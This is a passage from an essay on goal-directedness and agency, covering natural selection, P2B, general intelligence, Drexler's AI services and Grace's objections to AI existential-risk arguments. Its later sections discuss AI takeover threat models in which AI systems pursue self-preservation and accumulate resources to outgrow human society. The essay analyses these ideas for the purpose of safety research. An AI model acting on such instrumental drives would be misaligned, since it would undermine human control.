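| nearly 0% | 0.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 |

Cooperators drop from 90% of the population to about 5% in seven generations. If accidents also killed half of all offspring, then each generation a population of cooperators would grow by half, while a population of defectors would shrink by half until it died out.

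Fisher's theorem is true even here. At 90% cooperators, the variance in fitness is 0.325, and dividing it by the average of 2.89 gives a predicted rise of 0.11. The average would have risen to 3.00 if each variant's fitness had stayed the same. But there are now fewer cooperators, so everyone does worse and the average falls to 2.82. Fisher classed such losses as changes in the environment, but this one happened because selection favoured defectors, so the theorem doesn't support the view that selection aims at high average fitness.

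Selection can also fail to spread the fittest kind of organism when fitnesses are constant. In places with malaria, one copy of the sickle-cell gene gives some protection from the disease, but two copies cause a serious illness. Suppose fitness is 1 with one copy, 0.8 with none and 0 with two (these figures are invented). The population settles where one sixth of the gene copies are of the sickle-cell type, and then only 28% of newborns have the fittest combination. Selection can't raise that share further, because parents who each have one copy often have children with none or two.

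Wilson reports Okasha's conclusion that no theory justifies the general claim that natural selection maximises fitness, so biologists have to find out case by case whether it has. According to Veit, however, Gardner thinks Fisher's theorem shows that the individual organism is an agent whose agenda is to maximise its fitness, and Okasha replied that Gardner was reading his own agenda into Fisher.

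Spreading whichever variant currently leaves more offspring is almost a definition of selection. Treating this as selection's goal is more modest and fits the defectors as well as the cats, but it is uncomfortably close to giving a falling stone the goal of doing exactly what it does.

### Trying many options or acting once

In *Selection vs Control*, Abram Demski argues that the word "optimisation" covers two different processes, which he calls selection and control. A selection process tries many candidates, finds out how good each one is, and keeps the best. His main example is a computer program that tests one solution after another and then outputs a single answer. A control process, such as a heat-seeking missile, acts in the actual situation and gets only one path through it, so it can't try several routes and keep the one that hit.

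This affects how we measure optimisation. In a selection process, we can count the candidates and compare the winner with one picked at random. For the missile, we have to imagine what else it might have done, and observers may reasonably disagree about that. Powerful controllers often use selection internally. For example, a chess program is a controller in that it has to play each game well, but it chooses each move by evaluating many possible ones.

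Demski classifies evolution as a selection process. It tests genomes through the survival or death of the organisms they produce. A mouse at a junction can turn only one way, but a population can include mice that turn each way, and it can survive the loss of those that turn towards the cat. Selection has also produced a huge number of controllers, including the mouse.

Evolution isn't a tidy example of selection, though. In a standard selection process, a candidate's quality doesn't depend on earlier choices, but in evolution a defector's fitness depends on how many cooperators are left. Usually only the final output of selection matters too, so bad early attempts do no harm. Evolution has no final output, and every generation has to live well enough to produce the next one. Demski notes that this makes evolution look more like control, which typically has to perform acceptably throughout.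 He admits to being somewhat confused about where the distinction between selection and control ultimately lies, and evolution is one of the cases that make it difficult to draw.

### What selection lacks

Natural selection can't accept a loss now for a gain later, as the chess program does when it sacrifices its queen because it has calculated that it will win four moves later. A mutation that lowers fitness now tends to disappear, even if it would combine very well with another mutation a thousand generations later. Yudkowsky's *My Naturalistic Awakening* contrasts the blindness of natural selection with the lookahead of intelligent foresight. His *Thou Art Godshatter* describes selection as reasoning about consequences only in a loose sense, because it depends on consequences that have actually happened.

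Flightless island birds show how natural selection differs from planning. On remote islands with no ground predators, flight uses a lot of energy and brings little benefit, and many bird species there have lost it. Sailors later brought rats and cats. A planner who considered that risk might have kept the birds able to fly, but selection depended only on the conditions that earlier birds had met.

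Selection has no world model, because it doesn't use the birds' genes to predict which mutation would help before it occurs. We might still say that the genes contain a model of the island, since someone who studied them could infer a lot about the conditions in which the birds evolved. Selection also has no represented goal, because no part of the population stores a description of a well-adapted bird to compare with the living ones.

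These gaps matter for Dennett's view, since he thinks we can fully understand evolution only by taking the intentional stance towards "Mother Nature". Von Bülow (2014), in *Natural Selection and Dennett's Stances*, agrees that the physical stance misses real patterns in evolution, but argues that Mother Nature's beliefs add nothing to the explanation, because she just does what she "desires". A chess player's beliefs matter because she can misjudge the position and play a bad move as a result. A defender of Dennett could answer that Mother Nature "believed" the island would stay free of rats, but this seems to be just another way of saying that there hadn't been any rats.

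The biologist Ernst Mayr, as Okasha explains, had a narrower idea of goal-directed processes. In Mayr's view, an evolved program, mainly in the genes, guides such a process to an endpoint, where it stops. A salmon's journey home fits this description. Natural selection doesn't, because it has no endpoint and the programs Mayr had in mind are products of selection.

### How fast does selection work?

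In 1957 the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane tried to work out how fast selection can replace one version of a gene with another throughout a species by counting the deaths required. Suppose each organism has one copy of each gene, the population has constant size *N*, and the favoured version starts at frequency *p*<sub>0</sub>. If selection is weak, the replacement takes about *N* ln(1/*p*<sub>0</sub>) deaths in total. This total doesn't depend on the strength of selection, because weaker selection causes fewer deaths per generation but takes more generations. If the favoured version starts at a frequency of one in 10,000, the total is about 9.2 times the population size.

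The number of deaths is usually higher for organisms with two copies of each gene, because one copy can mask the other. Haldane took 30 times the population as typical. If selection accounts for the deaths of 10% of the population each generation, the average interval between completed replacements is 30/0.1 = 300 generations. For humans, at about 25 years per generation, that would be 7,500 years. Because this is an average interval between completions, a single gene could spread much faster.

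Haldane took selection on the peppered moth's colour to halve the survival of the losing form. He remarked that if ten other characters had been under equally strong selection, only one in 1,024 (½<sup>10</sup>) of the original type would have survived. This assumes that selection on each gene requires separate deaths. In the late 1960s John Maynard Smith and others pointed out that one death can contribute to selection on many genes at once. Suppose a wood has food for only half of its young birds, and those with the fewest helpful genes tend to starve. Half would have died anyway, and each death removes several unhelpful genes. The number 300 therefore depends on particular assumptions and is not a general speed limit.

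The peppered moth is also one of the best-measured cases of fast adaptation. Its dark form spread in the nineteenth century around British industrial cities, where soot had blackened the trees and made pale moths easier for birds to spot. After clean-air laws were introduced in the 1950s, Cyril Clarke and his colleagues trapped moths near Liverpool year after year. The dark form, which depends mainly on one gene, fell from over 90% around 1960 to under 20% by the mid-1990s. The moth has one generation a year, so this took about 35 generations.

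That is quick for evolution, but during most of those years many of the moths were still the wrong colour for the trees they rested on. Because selection responds only after conditions have changed, a population can spend a long time adapted to surroundings that no longer exist.

### Evolution under the definitions

The definitions in the earlier sections disagree about natural selection more than about almost any other test case.

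| Definition | Does natural selection qualify? |
|---|---|
| Persistence and plasticity | Yes, for a lineage whose surroundings stay fairly stable |
| Flint's optimizing system | Yes, but the target may be bad for everyone |
| Dennett's intentional stance | Partly, since the "desires" help with prediction and the "beliefs" don't |
| Orseau and colleagues' agent or device | Borderline for the moths, and a device for the defectors |
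| MEG | Unclear until someone specifies what selection's decisions and options are |
| Beliefs and desires that cause actions | No |
| Barandiaran and colleagues' self-maintaining agent | No, since selection has no body to keep going |
| Hubinger and colleagues' optimiser | No, since it stores no objective |
| Kenton and colleagues' adaptive agent | Depends on what counts as its policy |

The strangest result comes from Flint's definition, under which the population is an optimizing system whose target is universal defection. Any population that includes some defectors comes to consist almost entirely of them, and if someone adds cooperators later, they disappear again. The description is accurate, but someone who assumed that selection aims at fitness would have predicted the opposite.

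In the same example, the comparison between agents and devices favors treating selection as a device. The rule "multiply each variant's share by its fitness and divide by the average" is short and predicts what happens to both the moths and the defectors. The goal "raise average fitness" is about as short but gives the wrong prediction for the defectors. For the moths alone, the goal "match the trees" does roughly as well as the rule, so they are a borderline case like the thermostat.

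Natural selection meets half of Hubinger and colleagues' definition because it searches through a large number of possibilities. But it searches by producing real organisms rather than comparing plans internally, and it has no stored objective for selecting among them.

Under Kenton and colleagues' definition, an agent would change its policy if its actions had different effects. If we treat the supply of mutations as the policy, selection doesn't meet this definition, because as far as biologists can tell, mutations don't become more common just because they would be useful. A moth in a clean wood is no more likely to produce a pale mutant than one in a sooty wood. The definition is met if we treat the make-up of the whole lineage as the policy, since cleaning the air changed that make-up within a few decades. The verdict on the Go network similarly depended on whether we included its training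 process. If the policy is the lineage's make-up, then the lineage adapts through selection, and the lineage is a better candidate for having a goal than selection is, just as we attribute a goal to the thermostat and not to feedback.

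## Do humans, evolution and advanced AI form a separate class?

Most goal-directed systems gain nothing lasting from reaching their goals. A thermostat that has warmed the room is no better at warming it next time, and a wasp that has stocked one burrow has to start again with the next. People, however, can use one success to bring about another. A farmer who grows more grain than her family eats can trade the rest for a better plough, which makes next year's harvest larger. An evolving lineage can do something similar. Once some plants could live on land, their descendants spread into places where wood and seeds became useful. An advanced AI system, meaning a hypothetical one that can do most of what people can, might earn money, use it to rent more computers, and use those to earn more.

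This is the strongest reason to put humans, evolution and advanced AI in a class of their own. They are made of different things and work at very different speeds, but each can use what it has gained to gain more, with no obvious limit.

### Planning to plan better

Kumar and Kokotajlo (2021), in *P₂B*, explain how planners do this. They use "planner" to mean something that takes the actions its world model predicts will have good results. If no obvious action achieves the goal, the planner can leave the problem to its future self and put that future self in a better position to solve it. For example, a man reading his phone as he walks through a building glances up to find the door handle, so that a moment later he can plan where to put his hand.

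They call this strategy P2B, which stands for "plan to P2B better". A planner can follow it by improving its own planning, perhaps with new data or a faster method. It can also get better options, such as more money or a more useful location. Or it can increase the number of planners working towards its goal, by staying alive, hiring helpers, winning converts or building successors.

Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom had earlier listed instrumental goals that would help with almost any final goal. Kumar and Kokotajlo argued that every item on both lists, from self-preservation to better technology, is a case of P2B. They concede that this is nearly true by definition, because they use "planner" and "better" so broadly. They defend it only as a useful way to think about agency.

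One reader objected that the argument also works in reverse. We can say that resources are valuable because they improve future plans, or that better plans are valuable because they let us use more resources. This seems right, and it suggests that the loop between planning and resources is the important thing, and that neither is more basic than the other.

A planner that only prepared would never achieve its goal, so Kumar and Kokotajlo say it should take direct steps towards the goal whenever there are obvious ones. But they also think agents often end up pursuing a means for its own sake, as people sometimes do with money.

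### Agents as fires

Kokotajlo defined agents as P2B loops that succeed, and compared them with fire. A fire takes in heat, fuel and oxygen, gives out more heat, and spreads to more fuel. An agent starts with some data, money and power and uses them to get more. Fire can also burn many materials, such as wood, oil and paper, whereas hardly anything besides baking soda and vinegar will feed the vigorous reaction between them. Kokotajlo thinks agents matter for the same reason fire does, because planning works on so many kinds of problem.

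He acknowledged that this definition doesn't fully capture the ordinary concept of agency. A monk who gives away his possessions and spends thirty years copying manuscripts is clearly an agent, though he accumulates very little.

The comparison with fire also suggests how a smooth scale could have a threshold on it. Suppose that each cycle of the loop multiplies an agent's resources by a fixed number, and that two agents start with 100 units each. After 1,000 cycles, an agent whose number is 1.01 has about 2.1 million units, while one whose number is 0.99 has about 0.004. The two agents could be almost identical inside, as two diseases can be when one spreads and the other dies out. These figures are invented, and real growth is never this steady.

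The multiplier also depends on the surroundings. Yeast multiplies in fresh grape juice and stops when it has used up the sugar, although the yeast itself has changed little. If a multiplier above one were enough for membership, the yeast would belong to the class only while the sugar lasted. Membership therefore has to require something more, such as the ability to find a new kind of fuel when the old kind runs out.

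### Six levels of cognition

To explain why some loops are more adaptable than others, Kokotajlo uses a loose hierarchy of six levels, inspired by something Dennett wrote. An animal looking for food among mushrooms can illustrate the levels.

1. It does what worked for its ancestors. It avoids red mushrooms because earlier animals that avoided them survived.
2. It does what worked for it in the past. It ate a red mushroom once and was ill.
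3. It does what worked for others like it. It sees another animal eat brown mushrooms safely and copies it.
4. It does what worked when it imagined the results. It predicts what would happen if it boiled a mushroom first, and acts on the prediction.
5. It learns from experience how to think. It finds out which decisions are worth a long deliberation and which aren't.
6. It takes ways of thinking from others, or imagines how a new way would work out. It reads about controlled experiments and starts to test mushrooms in that way.

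Each level takes more computation than the one below it but works in more kinds of situations. Nobody uses the highest level all the time. Kokotajlo gives the example of brushing your teeth, which may take some planning at first but soon becomes automatic, much as a rat's lever-pressing can become a habit.

The upper levels are hard to tell apart in practice. Kokotajlo put humans at level 6, though he thought most of their thinking happens at lower levels. One reader put most people at levels 4 and 5, because few can predict the results of an unfamiliar way of reasoning. Kokotajlo agreed that copying a method is much easier than imagining its effects, and that the two should be separate levels.

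He first drew the line around agents at level 4, where planning begins. The line is somewhat blurry, because a level 3 system can behave much like a planner as long as it has good examples to copy. A shopkeeper who imitates every successful shop in town may grow rich without working out why their methods succeed. She gets into trouble only when she faces a problem that nobody around her has solved.

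Kokotajlo later preferred a broader criterion that counts any self-sustaining loop that uses instrumental resources and spreads to acquire more of them. He still expected the big loops to have planners directing them, and the very biggest to have something at level 6 or above. He called the whole theory "a beta version at best" and said he had offered nothing like a proof or a decisive experiment.

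### Is general intelligence all or nothing?

A process that keeps finding new resources to sustain itself has to deal with situations unlike any it has met before. Ruthenis (2023), in *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take on Alignment*, argues that a system either has this general ability or lacks it. If that is true, there is a sharp boundary in how minds work, as well as in how many resources they end up with.

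The argument relies on a comparison with Turing-completeness, the ability to run any program given enough time and memory. A basic pocket calculator isn't Turing-complete, and making it faster wouldn't let it run a word processor. The Game of Life is Turing-complete, so someone could in principle build a chess computer out of its cells. So there is at least one important ability that systems have either completely or not at all.

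Ruthenis thinks that human thought is universal in a similar way. People can model any mathematical object, and they can treat many parts as a single thing with its own rules. For example, they can think of a long series of chess moves as a strategy, or a mass of traders as a market. Any agent in a world too big to model in full detail has to simplify like this, and it can't know in advance what the simplified objects will be like.

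On this account, general intelligence combines the ability to model any new situation with a planning method that can use any such model. If you describe a new board game to someone, she can work out some good strategies before she plays it. Ruthenis thinks that an animal, by contrast, has to taste an unfamiliar fruit to learn whether it is good. Ruthenis also holds that every step of general reasoning is a step towards some outcome, so anything generally intelligent must be goal-directed, although its goal might change from moment to moment.

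Several readers thought the comparison with Turing-completeness supported the opposite conclusion. The threshold for Turing-completeness is so low that the few simple rules of the Game of Life meet it. General-purpose computers met it decades ago, and people have combined them with planning programs in many ways without any sudden jump to general intelligence. The difference between a person and an ordinary computer must therefore lie mostly in the planning method.

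Ruthenis replied that planning of this kind requires Turing-completeness, which is all-or-nothing, and so is all-or-nothing too. But this doesn't follow, because an ability can have an all-or-nothing requirement and still vary in degree. Taxi drivers need a licence, which people either have or don't, yet they range from terrible to excellent. Similarly, a system that can't model new situations at all may lack general intelligence completely, but systems that can might still be general to very different degrees.

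Strict Turing-completeness also requires unlimited memory, which no brain has. One reader saw a binary difference between minds only when focusing on this requirement, and saw a wide range of abilities when thinking about actual minds. Ruthenis treats such limits as a matter of quantity, which people can partly overcome with pen and paper. *Do any humans have the general-intelligence property?*, a comment defending the argument, similarly says that almost all humans have the property, but that their brains' computing power and their inability to rewrite their own instincts limit what they can do with it.

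Ruthenis allows for a delay between acquiring general intelligence and showing it, pointing out that people with modern-sized brains lived as hunter-gatherers for thousands of years before they built civilisations. This is reasonable, but it makes the claim that there is a threshold hard to test. A reader who rejected the threshold thought that humans at first understood the world no better than other species did, and came to understand it through accumulated work. Both accounts predict a long period in which little seems to happen.

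Another reader proposed a compromise, in which general intelligence resembles the sum of a geometric series. If a discovery of size 1 leads to further discoveries of size *r*, those lead to more of size *r*², and so on, then the total is 1/(1 − *r*) when *r* is below 1. The total is 2 when *r* = 0.5, 5 when *r* = 0.8 and 10 when *r* = 0.9, and it has no limit when *r* reaches 1. This version keeps the threshold but fits the evidence from animals better, because a system just below the threshold can do far more than one well below it.

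### Which systems each criterion lets in

Kumar, Kokotajlo and Ruthenis wanted to explain why advanced AI might be powerful or dangerous, and they didn't need a class that includes evolution to do that. Kokotajlo considered two criteria, planning and accumulation, which produce rather different groups.

| System | Does it plan? | Can it use its gains to keep gaining more? |
|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No | No |
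| Digger wasp | Apparently not | No, though her lineage can |
| Detouring spider | Yes, for one kind of task | No, though its lineage can |
| Chess program | Yes, within chess | Only until the game ends |
| Evolving lineage | No | Yes |
| One human being | Yes | Yes, mostly with other people's help |
| Human society | Partly, through its members | Yes |
| Advanced AI agent | Yes, by assumption | Yes, by assumption |

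If planning is the criterion, the class excludes evolution, because natural selection can't favor a change that is harmful now on the grounds that it will lead to a benefit later. The class includes some animals, among them the spiders that choose a route and follow it after losing sight of their prey. It also includes the chess program, which was supposed to be a typical narrow system.

Kumar and Kokotajlo use a looser definition of planning, which includes even more systems. They count a collection of rules of thumb as planning if it behaves much as a planner would in the relevant environments. By that definition, the wasp might be planning on an ordinary day but not when an experimenter moves her cricket. They suspect that replacing calculation with rules of thumb tends to make a system more brittle, meaning it behaves like a planner in fewer environments. That is plausible, but it makes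 the difference between the wasp and a person a matter of degree.

If the criterion is open-ended accumulation, evolution belongs in the class after all, because lineages accumulate changes over many generations. In Richard Lenski's long-running experiment with the bacterium *E. coli*, one of twelve populations evolved the ability to feed on citrate after more than 30,000 generations, although the chemical had been in its flasks all along. No single bacterium accumulated much, and neither do most animals. For example, a squirrel that stores nuts all autumn is no better equipped to find nuts the following year, except for what it may have learned.

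The same is true, to a lesser extent, of people. Someone alone on an island might build a hut and a fishing net, but she wouldn't go on to build a steel mill. The loop that led from stone tools to computers depends on cumulative culture, so it involves whole societies. An evolving lineage is therefore more naturally compared to human society than to an individual person. Kokotajlo counts corporations among these loops too.

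A class defined by accumulation would also include things that have no goals. Money in a savings account that pays 1% a year doubles in about 70 years, and a forest fire spreads for as long as it has fuel. We could exclude these because they can't switch to a new source of growth, but then the class would be defined mostly by the ability to adapt.

Evolution raises a further difficulty, because it meets Kokotajlo's broader criterion only if we drop the part of P2B in which an agent accumulates things in order to use them. Money and information are instrumental resources because they help with some further goal. A lineage's gains from spreading and adapting don't serve any such goal, since spreading is the nearest thing it has to a goal.

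Ruthenis's criterion doesn't produce the combined class either. It includes humans and the kind of AI system that Ruthenis worries about, but not evolution. Ruthenis requires the abilities to model new situations and to plan, and evolution has neither. One reader nevertheless thought the definition would also cover the training process behind large neural networks, as a weak form of general intelligence comparable to evolution.

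Humans, evolution and advanced AI therefore form a separate class only by the criterion least related to having a goal. That class may still be worth studying, because its members change the world more than anything else does.

### Several scales instead of one

A different objection is that agency isn't a single property. Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, describes it with five dimensions:

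- goal-directedness, which in its minimal form means seeking out certain states and holding on to them when something interferes;
- autonomy, or being able to start acting without anyone's prompting and to learn new behaviour;
- efficacy, or affecting the world without anyone else's help;
- planning, which requires learning that one outcome can be useful for getting another;
- intentionality, or acting for reasons.

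A system can score high on some of these dimensions and low on others. A person with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only by moving her eyes, scores high on all of them except efficacy. Dung says that one system has more agency overall than another only if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. By that rule, we can't rank natural selection against a chess program, because selection has far more effect on the world and needs nobody to start it, but only the program plans.

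The only boundary in this account is the minimal goal-directedness a system needs to be an agent at all. A table is not an agent because it does nothing, and a pocket calculator is not one because it doesn't keep seeking any state. But every living thing is an agent, even a bacterium, so the boundary is much too low to separate humans from other animals.

High scores on the different dimensions could still occur together, as feathers and wings do in birds. In *Agency in Humans and AI*, Chai and Railton (2025) describe each agent by its levels of seven capacities, including representation, planning and learning. Each capacity may vary continuously, but they suggest that clusters of agents with similar levels might correspond to different types of agent.

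Chai and Railton's simplest examples are a sponge larva, which can swim towards light and find a place to settle but can't plan, and a robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room and checks it for dust. They see little reason to deny that these are agents of a limited kind. They contrast both with a grain of sand in a current, which might move in the same pattern as the larva.

Chai and Railton also explain why the capacities might develop together. An agent that acts on its expectations finds out when they are wrong, and what it learns helps it act. If this process speeds up as an agent gets better at both, we might find many simple agents, a few very capable ones, and not much in between. If it slows down, there would be more agents in between. Both results are compatible with a continuous space.

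The biologist Michael Levin also argues for a continuum, on which he places cells, tissues, animals, people and machines. He compares them by the size of the largest goals they can pursue, measured in space and time. A bacterium responds to the sugar around it over a few moments. A dog may care about its territory this week, but not about what happens next month two towns away. A person can work for something that will happen on another continent after her death.

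Levin's scale suits cells and animals better than evolution, whose effects extend over the whole planet and billions of years although selection involves no foresight. It also doesn't show whether systems are spread evenly along it. A gap between systems whose goals extend over days and systems whose goals extend over centuries would be large, even though no exact number of days marks its edge.

### When the parts of an agent come apart

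Treating powerful agents as a class assumes that certain abilities usually occur in the same system. A woman making tea has a goal, knows where the kettle is, plans the steps, and can carry them out. But separate systems can supply the goal, the knowledge of the situation, the planning and the power to act. Google Maps plans a route to a destination the user chooses. A doctor treating a patient in a coma plans and carries out the treatment, but ideally the patient's wishes supply the goal. In a company, the board makes decisions, the staff carry them out, and the goal of making money for shareholders comes with the company's legal form.

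Planning for a goal doesn't require having it. A homeowner can work out how a burglar would get into her house, and fit a better lock, without wanting to steal anything. AI systems might be able to do the same, producing plans for whatever goal a user gives them. It could be difficult to build a system that plans well in general without it acquiring some goals of its own, which might distort its plans, but nobody has shown that this is unavoidable.

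*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) bases its account of advanced AI on this kind of separation. Drexler expects most AI systems to provide services. LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines an AI service as a system that delivers bounded results for some task using bounded resources in bounded time. Drexler's main example is translation. A superhuman translator might need to know a great deal about history, psychology and engineering, but it would use that knowledge only to turn one text into another. It wouldn't need to gather money or protect itself, because neither would improve the current translation.

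Drexler's model includes a loop in which AI improves AI. One system might search for better network designs, another might test them, and engineers could use the results to build better versions of both. The technology as a whole would improve faster and faster, though no single system would need to modify itself or pursue any goal beyond its own task. The research process seems to meet Kokotajlo's broader criterion, because it accumulates knowledge and computing power and uses them to get more. This is awkward for the criterion, since the goals belong to the people who commission the work.

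Kokotajlo argues that humans with AI tools won't stay ahead of AI agents, because the agents can use the tools too. He compares the human to the rider of a dirt bike, who helps to steer by shifting her weight, whereas a passenger in a more powerful vehicle contributes nothing during the journey. A person who insisted on doing part of an AI system's work would slow it down, so in the long run she could compete only by staying out of the way. If the system still pursued her goals, Kokotajlo would call it an AI agent aligned with humans rather than a human with tools.

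This argument is fairly convincing where speed decides who wins. A trader who has to approve every purchase can't compete with a program that buys and sells in milliseconds. Drexler accepts that competition may push people to hand over such decisions, but he sees much less pressure to hand over strategic ones, where mistakes do more harm, speed matters less, and people have time to evaluate the advice. A government negotiating a treaty loses little by taking an extra day to read what its AI adviser proposes. Kokotajlo could reply that a rival with better judgement would still gain an advantage across many such decisions, but the advantage would depend on how much the government's own judgement made the advice worse.

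Events since 2019 have partly supported each of them. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* criticises Drexler's report for neglecting foundation models (large, broadly trained systems that people adapt to many tasks) and for leaving the impression that developers would train a new model from scratch for each job. Looking back in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler admitted that he had expected specialised systems, whereas one general model could provide many different services. He thought the world still looked more like his model than like a world of independent agents. But he concluded that general agents might be easier to build than he had believed, and that people would probably build them even though AI services made them less valuable.

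If both kinds of loop exist, a small advantage could matter a lot. Kokotajlo imagines a magical purple fire that burns slightly better than ordinary fire, and expects it to end up burning more of a city than the ordinary fire does, even if it starts later and in a small corner. The main exceptions are when the ordinary fire burns the city down first, or surrounds the purple fire and uses up the fuel nearby.

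A made-up example shows how much these exceptions matter. Suppose one loop starts with 1,000 units and grows by 1% a cycle, and another starts with 1 unit and grows by 2%. The smaller loop catches up after about 700 cycles, when each has a little over a million units. But if only 100,000 units are available, the two loops use them up after about 450 cycles, and the faster-growing one ends with just 8% of the total. Both loops have multipliers above one, so an AI system could outgrow human society without belonging to a different class.

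## Does weak or slow pursuit still count?

A mouse that goes to the cheese 55% of the time is hard to tell from one that chooses at random, and a tree's root may take weeks to reach water. If every tendency towards an outcome counted as pursuing a goal, however weak or slow, nearly everything would have goals, including a die loaded to land on six.

If only strong and fast pursuit counted, goal-directedness would mean little more than power. People usually think of power as the ability to get what one wants. If wanting required that ability, nobody could want something they lacked the power to get. Yet a man who loses his savings on a failed restaurant may have wanted to make money just as much as a rival who succeeded.

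### Can a system be bad at reaching its goal?

The review that collected five tests for a definition of goal-directedness required only minimal competence of a goal-directed system. On Dennett's approach, a good chess player and a bad one both want to win but have different beliefs about the position.

Under a structural definition, a system can have a goal without ever making progress towards it. Suppose a chess program searches for the best move, but a wiring fault replaces every move it chooses with a random legal one. Hubinger and colleagues would still count the program as an optimiser, because it stores an objective and searches against it, even though it now plays no better than chance. Flint's definition instead requires an optimizing system to reach its target set, so a beginner who tries to win but loses every game isn't part of a system that tends towards her winning.

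Pursuing a goal seems to require some competence. If a man says he is trying to win at chess but picks his moves by rolling a die, most people will doubt him. A beginner loses to a grandmaster just as reliably as he would, but she moves her queen away when her opponent attacks it, and she would nearly always beat him. So perhaps a system only needs to be competent in some circumstances.

Even this may be too strict. For centuries, people tried to square the circle, which means using only a ruler and compass to construct a square with the same area as a given circle. In 1882 Ferdinand von Lindemann proved that it can't be done, so no change of circumstances would have let them succeed. They were still competent at the steps, since they drew the lines they meant to draw and gave up constructions in which they found mistakes. It seems reasonable for anyone who judges by behaviour to require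 this much competence, since otherwise nothing would show which goal the system had. But it is only needed as evidence of the goal, and an engineer who can inspect the faulty chess program can find that evidence even if the program plays badly.

Efficiency is harder to separate from having a goal, but a design the reviewers described suggests that it is possible. Jessica Taylor, an alignment researcher, proposed systems called quantilizers, which rank the available actions by utility and choose at random from the top few per cent. The hope is that a quantilizer could run a successful paperclip factory without trying to turn as much of the universe as possible into paperclips.

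Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely actions, each with a different outcome. A system that always picks the best one has a MEG of ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats, for the goal of getting the best outcome. A quantilizer that picks at random from the best hundred has a MEG of ln 10, or 2.3 nats, for the goal of getting one of the hundred best. Its score is lower because its actions are less predictable, but if the factory makes all the paperclips its owner needs, it would be odd to say that the quantilizer is only a third as goal-directed.

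### The mouse that is right 55% of the time

For a mouse that goes towards the cheese with probability 0.55, the MEG for a single decision is

0.55 ln 0.55 + 0.45 ln 0.45 + ln 2 ≈ 0.005 nats.

A perfect mouse scores 0.69, nearly 140 times as much.

Scores for independent decisions add up, so the weak mouse scores about 5 nats over 1,000 decisions, more than a perfect mouse scores in seven. MacDermott and colleagues interpret MEG as the amount of evidence for a goal-directed policy over a random one, and note that larger decision problems give more chances to see that evidence. Five nats correspond to odds of about 150 to 1, but this is an average. In about 6% of runs of 1,000 decisions, the mouse's choices would, by chance, fit a fair coin better than the goal-directed policy.

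This works only if the decisions are independent. If the mouse decided each morning whether to chase or avoid cheese and stuck to that all day, an observer would learn nothing more after its first choice of the day.

The mouse finds about 550 pieces of cheese in 1,000 attempts, compared with 500 by chance. Neither the score per decision nor the total score measures how much difference this makes, which depends on how often a system acts and on what is at stake each time. A president who makes one correct choice between war and peace provides no more evidence of a goal than a perfect mouse does at one junction, although far more is at stake.

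Roulette shows how much these quantities can differ. On a wheel with a single zero, a bet on red loses 19 times out of 37, which is barely more than half, but over a million £10 bets the casino makes about £270,000.

| System | Strength per decision or spin (nats) | Total evidence (nats) | Average effect compared with a fair coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak mouse, one decision | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.05 extra pieces of cheese |
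| Weak mouse, 1,000 decisions | 0.005 | 5 | 50 extra pieces |
| Perfect mouse, one decision | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.5 extra pieces |
| Perfect mouse, 1,000 decisions | 0.69 | 693 | 500 extra pieces |
| Roulette wheel, a million bets on red | 0.0004 | 365 | £270,000 for the casino |

The wheel has the weakest tendency of the three, but there is far more total evidence for its tendency than for the weak mouse's. The wheel still isn't trying to make money for the casino, and even enough spins to prove that it favours the casino can't show that it is pursuing a goal.

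### How slow is too slow?

Suppose a follower is chasing a target along a straight line. Each day the follower closes a fraction *r* of the distance between them, while the target moves another *v* units away. If the distance at the start of the day is *L*, it changes by *v* − *rL* during the day. It stops changing when these two terms are equal, so the lag settles at

*L* = *v*/*r*.

If *v* is 1 unit a day, a follower with *r* = 0.5 eventually stays 2 units behind, and one with *r* = 0.01 eventually stays 100 units behind. If both start level with the target, both are 1 unit behind after a day. The lags are about 2 and 10 units after ten days, and about 2 and 63 after a hundred.

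If the target stands still, slow pursuit only takes longer. Both followers get arbitrarily close to the target, but the fast one halves its distance every day and the slow one every 69 days. If the target moves, whether a lag of 100 units counts as failure depends on how close the follower has to be. A hawk that is always slightly behind the pigeon goes hungry, but a shop that adjusts its prices three months late may do perfectly well.

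Speed therefore matters only relative to the surroundings. If everything slowed down a thousandfold, *v* and *r* would fall by the same factor and the lag would stay the same. In a time-lapse film, a bean plant's shoot sweeps around in circles until it touches a pole, then climbs it. Speeding up the film doesn't give the plant a goal, so the plant's slowness can't be a reason to deny that it has one. Natural selection is also slow, but it was fast enough for peppered moths to mostly catch up with the colour of their trees, and too slow for many flightless island birds to adapt before rats arrived.

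A slow agent can also fail because it has faster rivals. A slow mouse alone in a maze gets the cheese every time. If an experimenter adds a faster mouse that always gets there first, the slow one never eats, though it still has the same goal and may make exactly the same turns as before.

### Could AI systems pursue goals too weakly to be dangerous?

How strongly a system pursues its goals matters a great deal in a common argument that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk), breaks the argument into three claims: superhuman AI systems will probably be goal-directed, the outcomes they aim for will probably be about as bad for humans as an empty universe, and such systems would be able to take control of the future.

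Grace objects that "goal-directed" may mean something weaker in the first step than the second step needs. The second step works for utility maximisers, which always do whatever maximises a particular utility function given their beliefs, and so have a reason to want control of anything that could help them at all. For example, a person who wants everything to be red and a person who wants everything to be a cube could both be satisfied with a world of red cubes, but if each project might fail for lack of energy, they will fight over the energy.

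A system can tend to bring about an outcome without taking every opportunity to do so. Grace calls systems that push towards goals without maximising utility "pseudo-agents". Every real system with goals, including humans, is a pseudo-agent, because none has enough computing power to maximise utility exactly. She describes something like a spectrum, with a thermostat at one end and a thermostat that also controls the windows further along. A system near the other end keeps the room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit by upgrading the house, paying for research and building a mining empire. She adds that one dimension may not be enough, since a system's tendency to make itself more coherent could vary separately from how consistently it judges its options.

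"Weak pseudo-agents" make an outcome much more likely but act less like maximisers than humans do. Her example is a machine that tidies a house by following a huge number of rules such as "if the body is in the hallway, move north". The machine doesn't look for new ways to tidy, and it has no rule that would lead it to redesign itself.

The tidying machine is weak in a different way from the mouse, because it pursues tidiness by only a few routes. Its strength per decision could still be very high, since it might succeed 99% of the time. A person who tidies badly but would think of hiring a cleaner is the stronger agent in Grace's sense.

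Short time horizons also limit pursuit. Grace points out that someone who cares most about winning the timed chess game in front of her shouldn't spend her time gathering resources to invest in better chess-playing. This is true even if she is a perfect maximiser.

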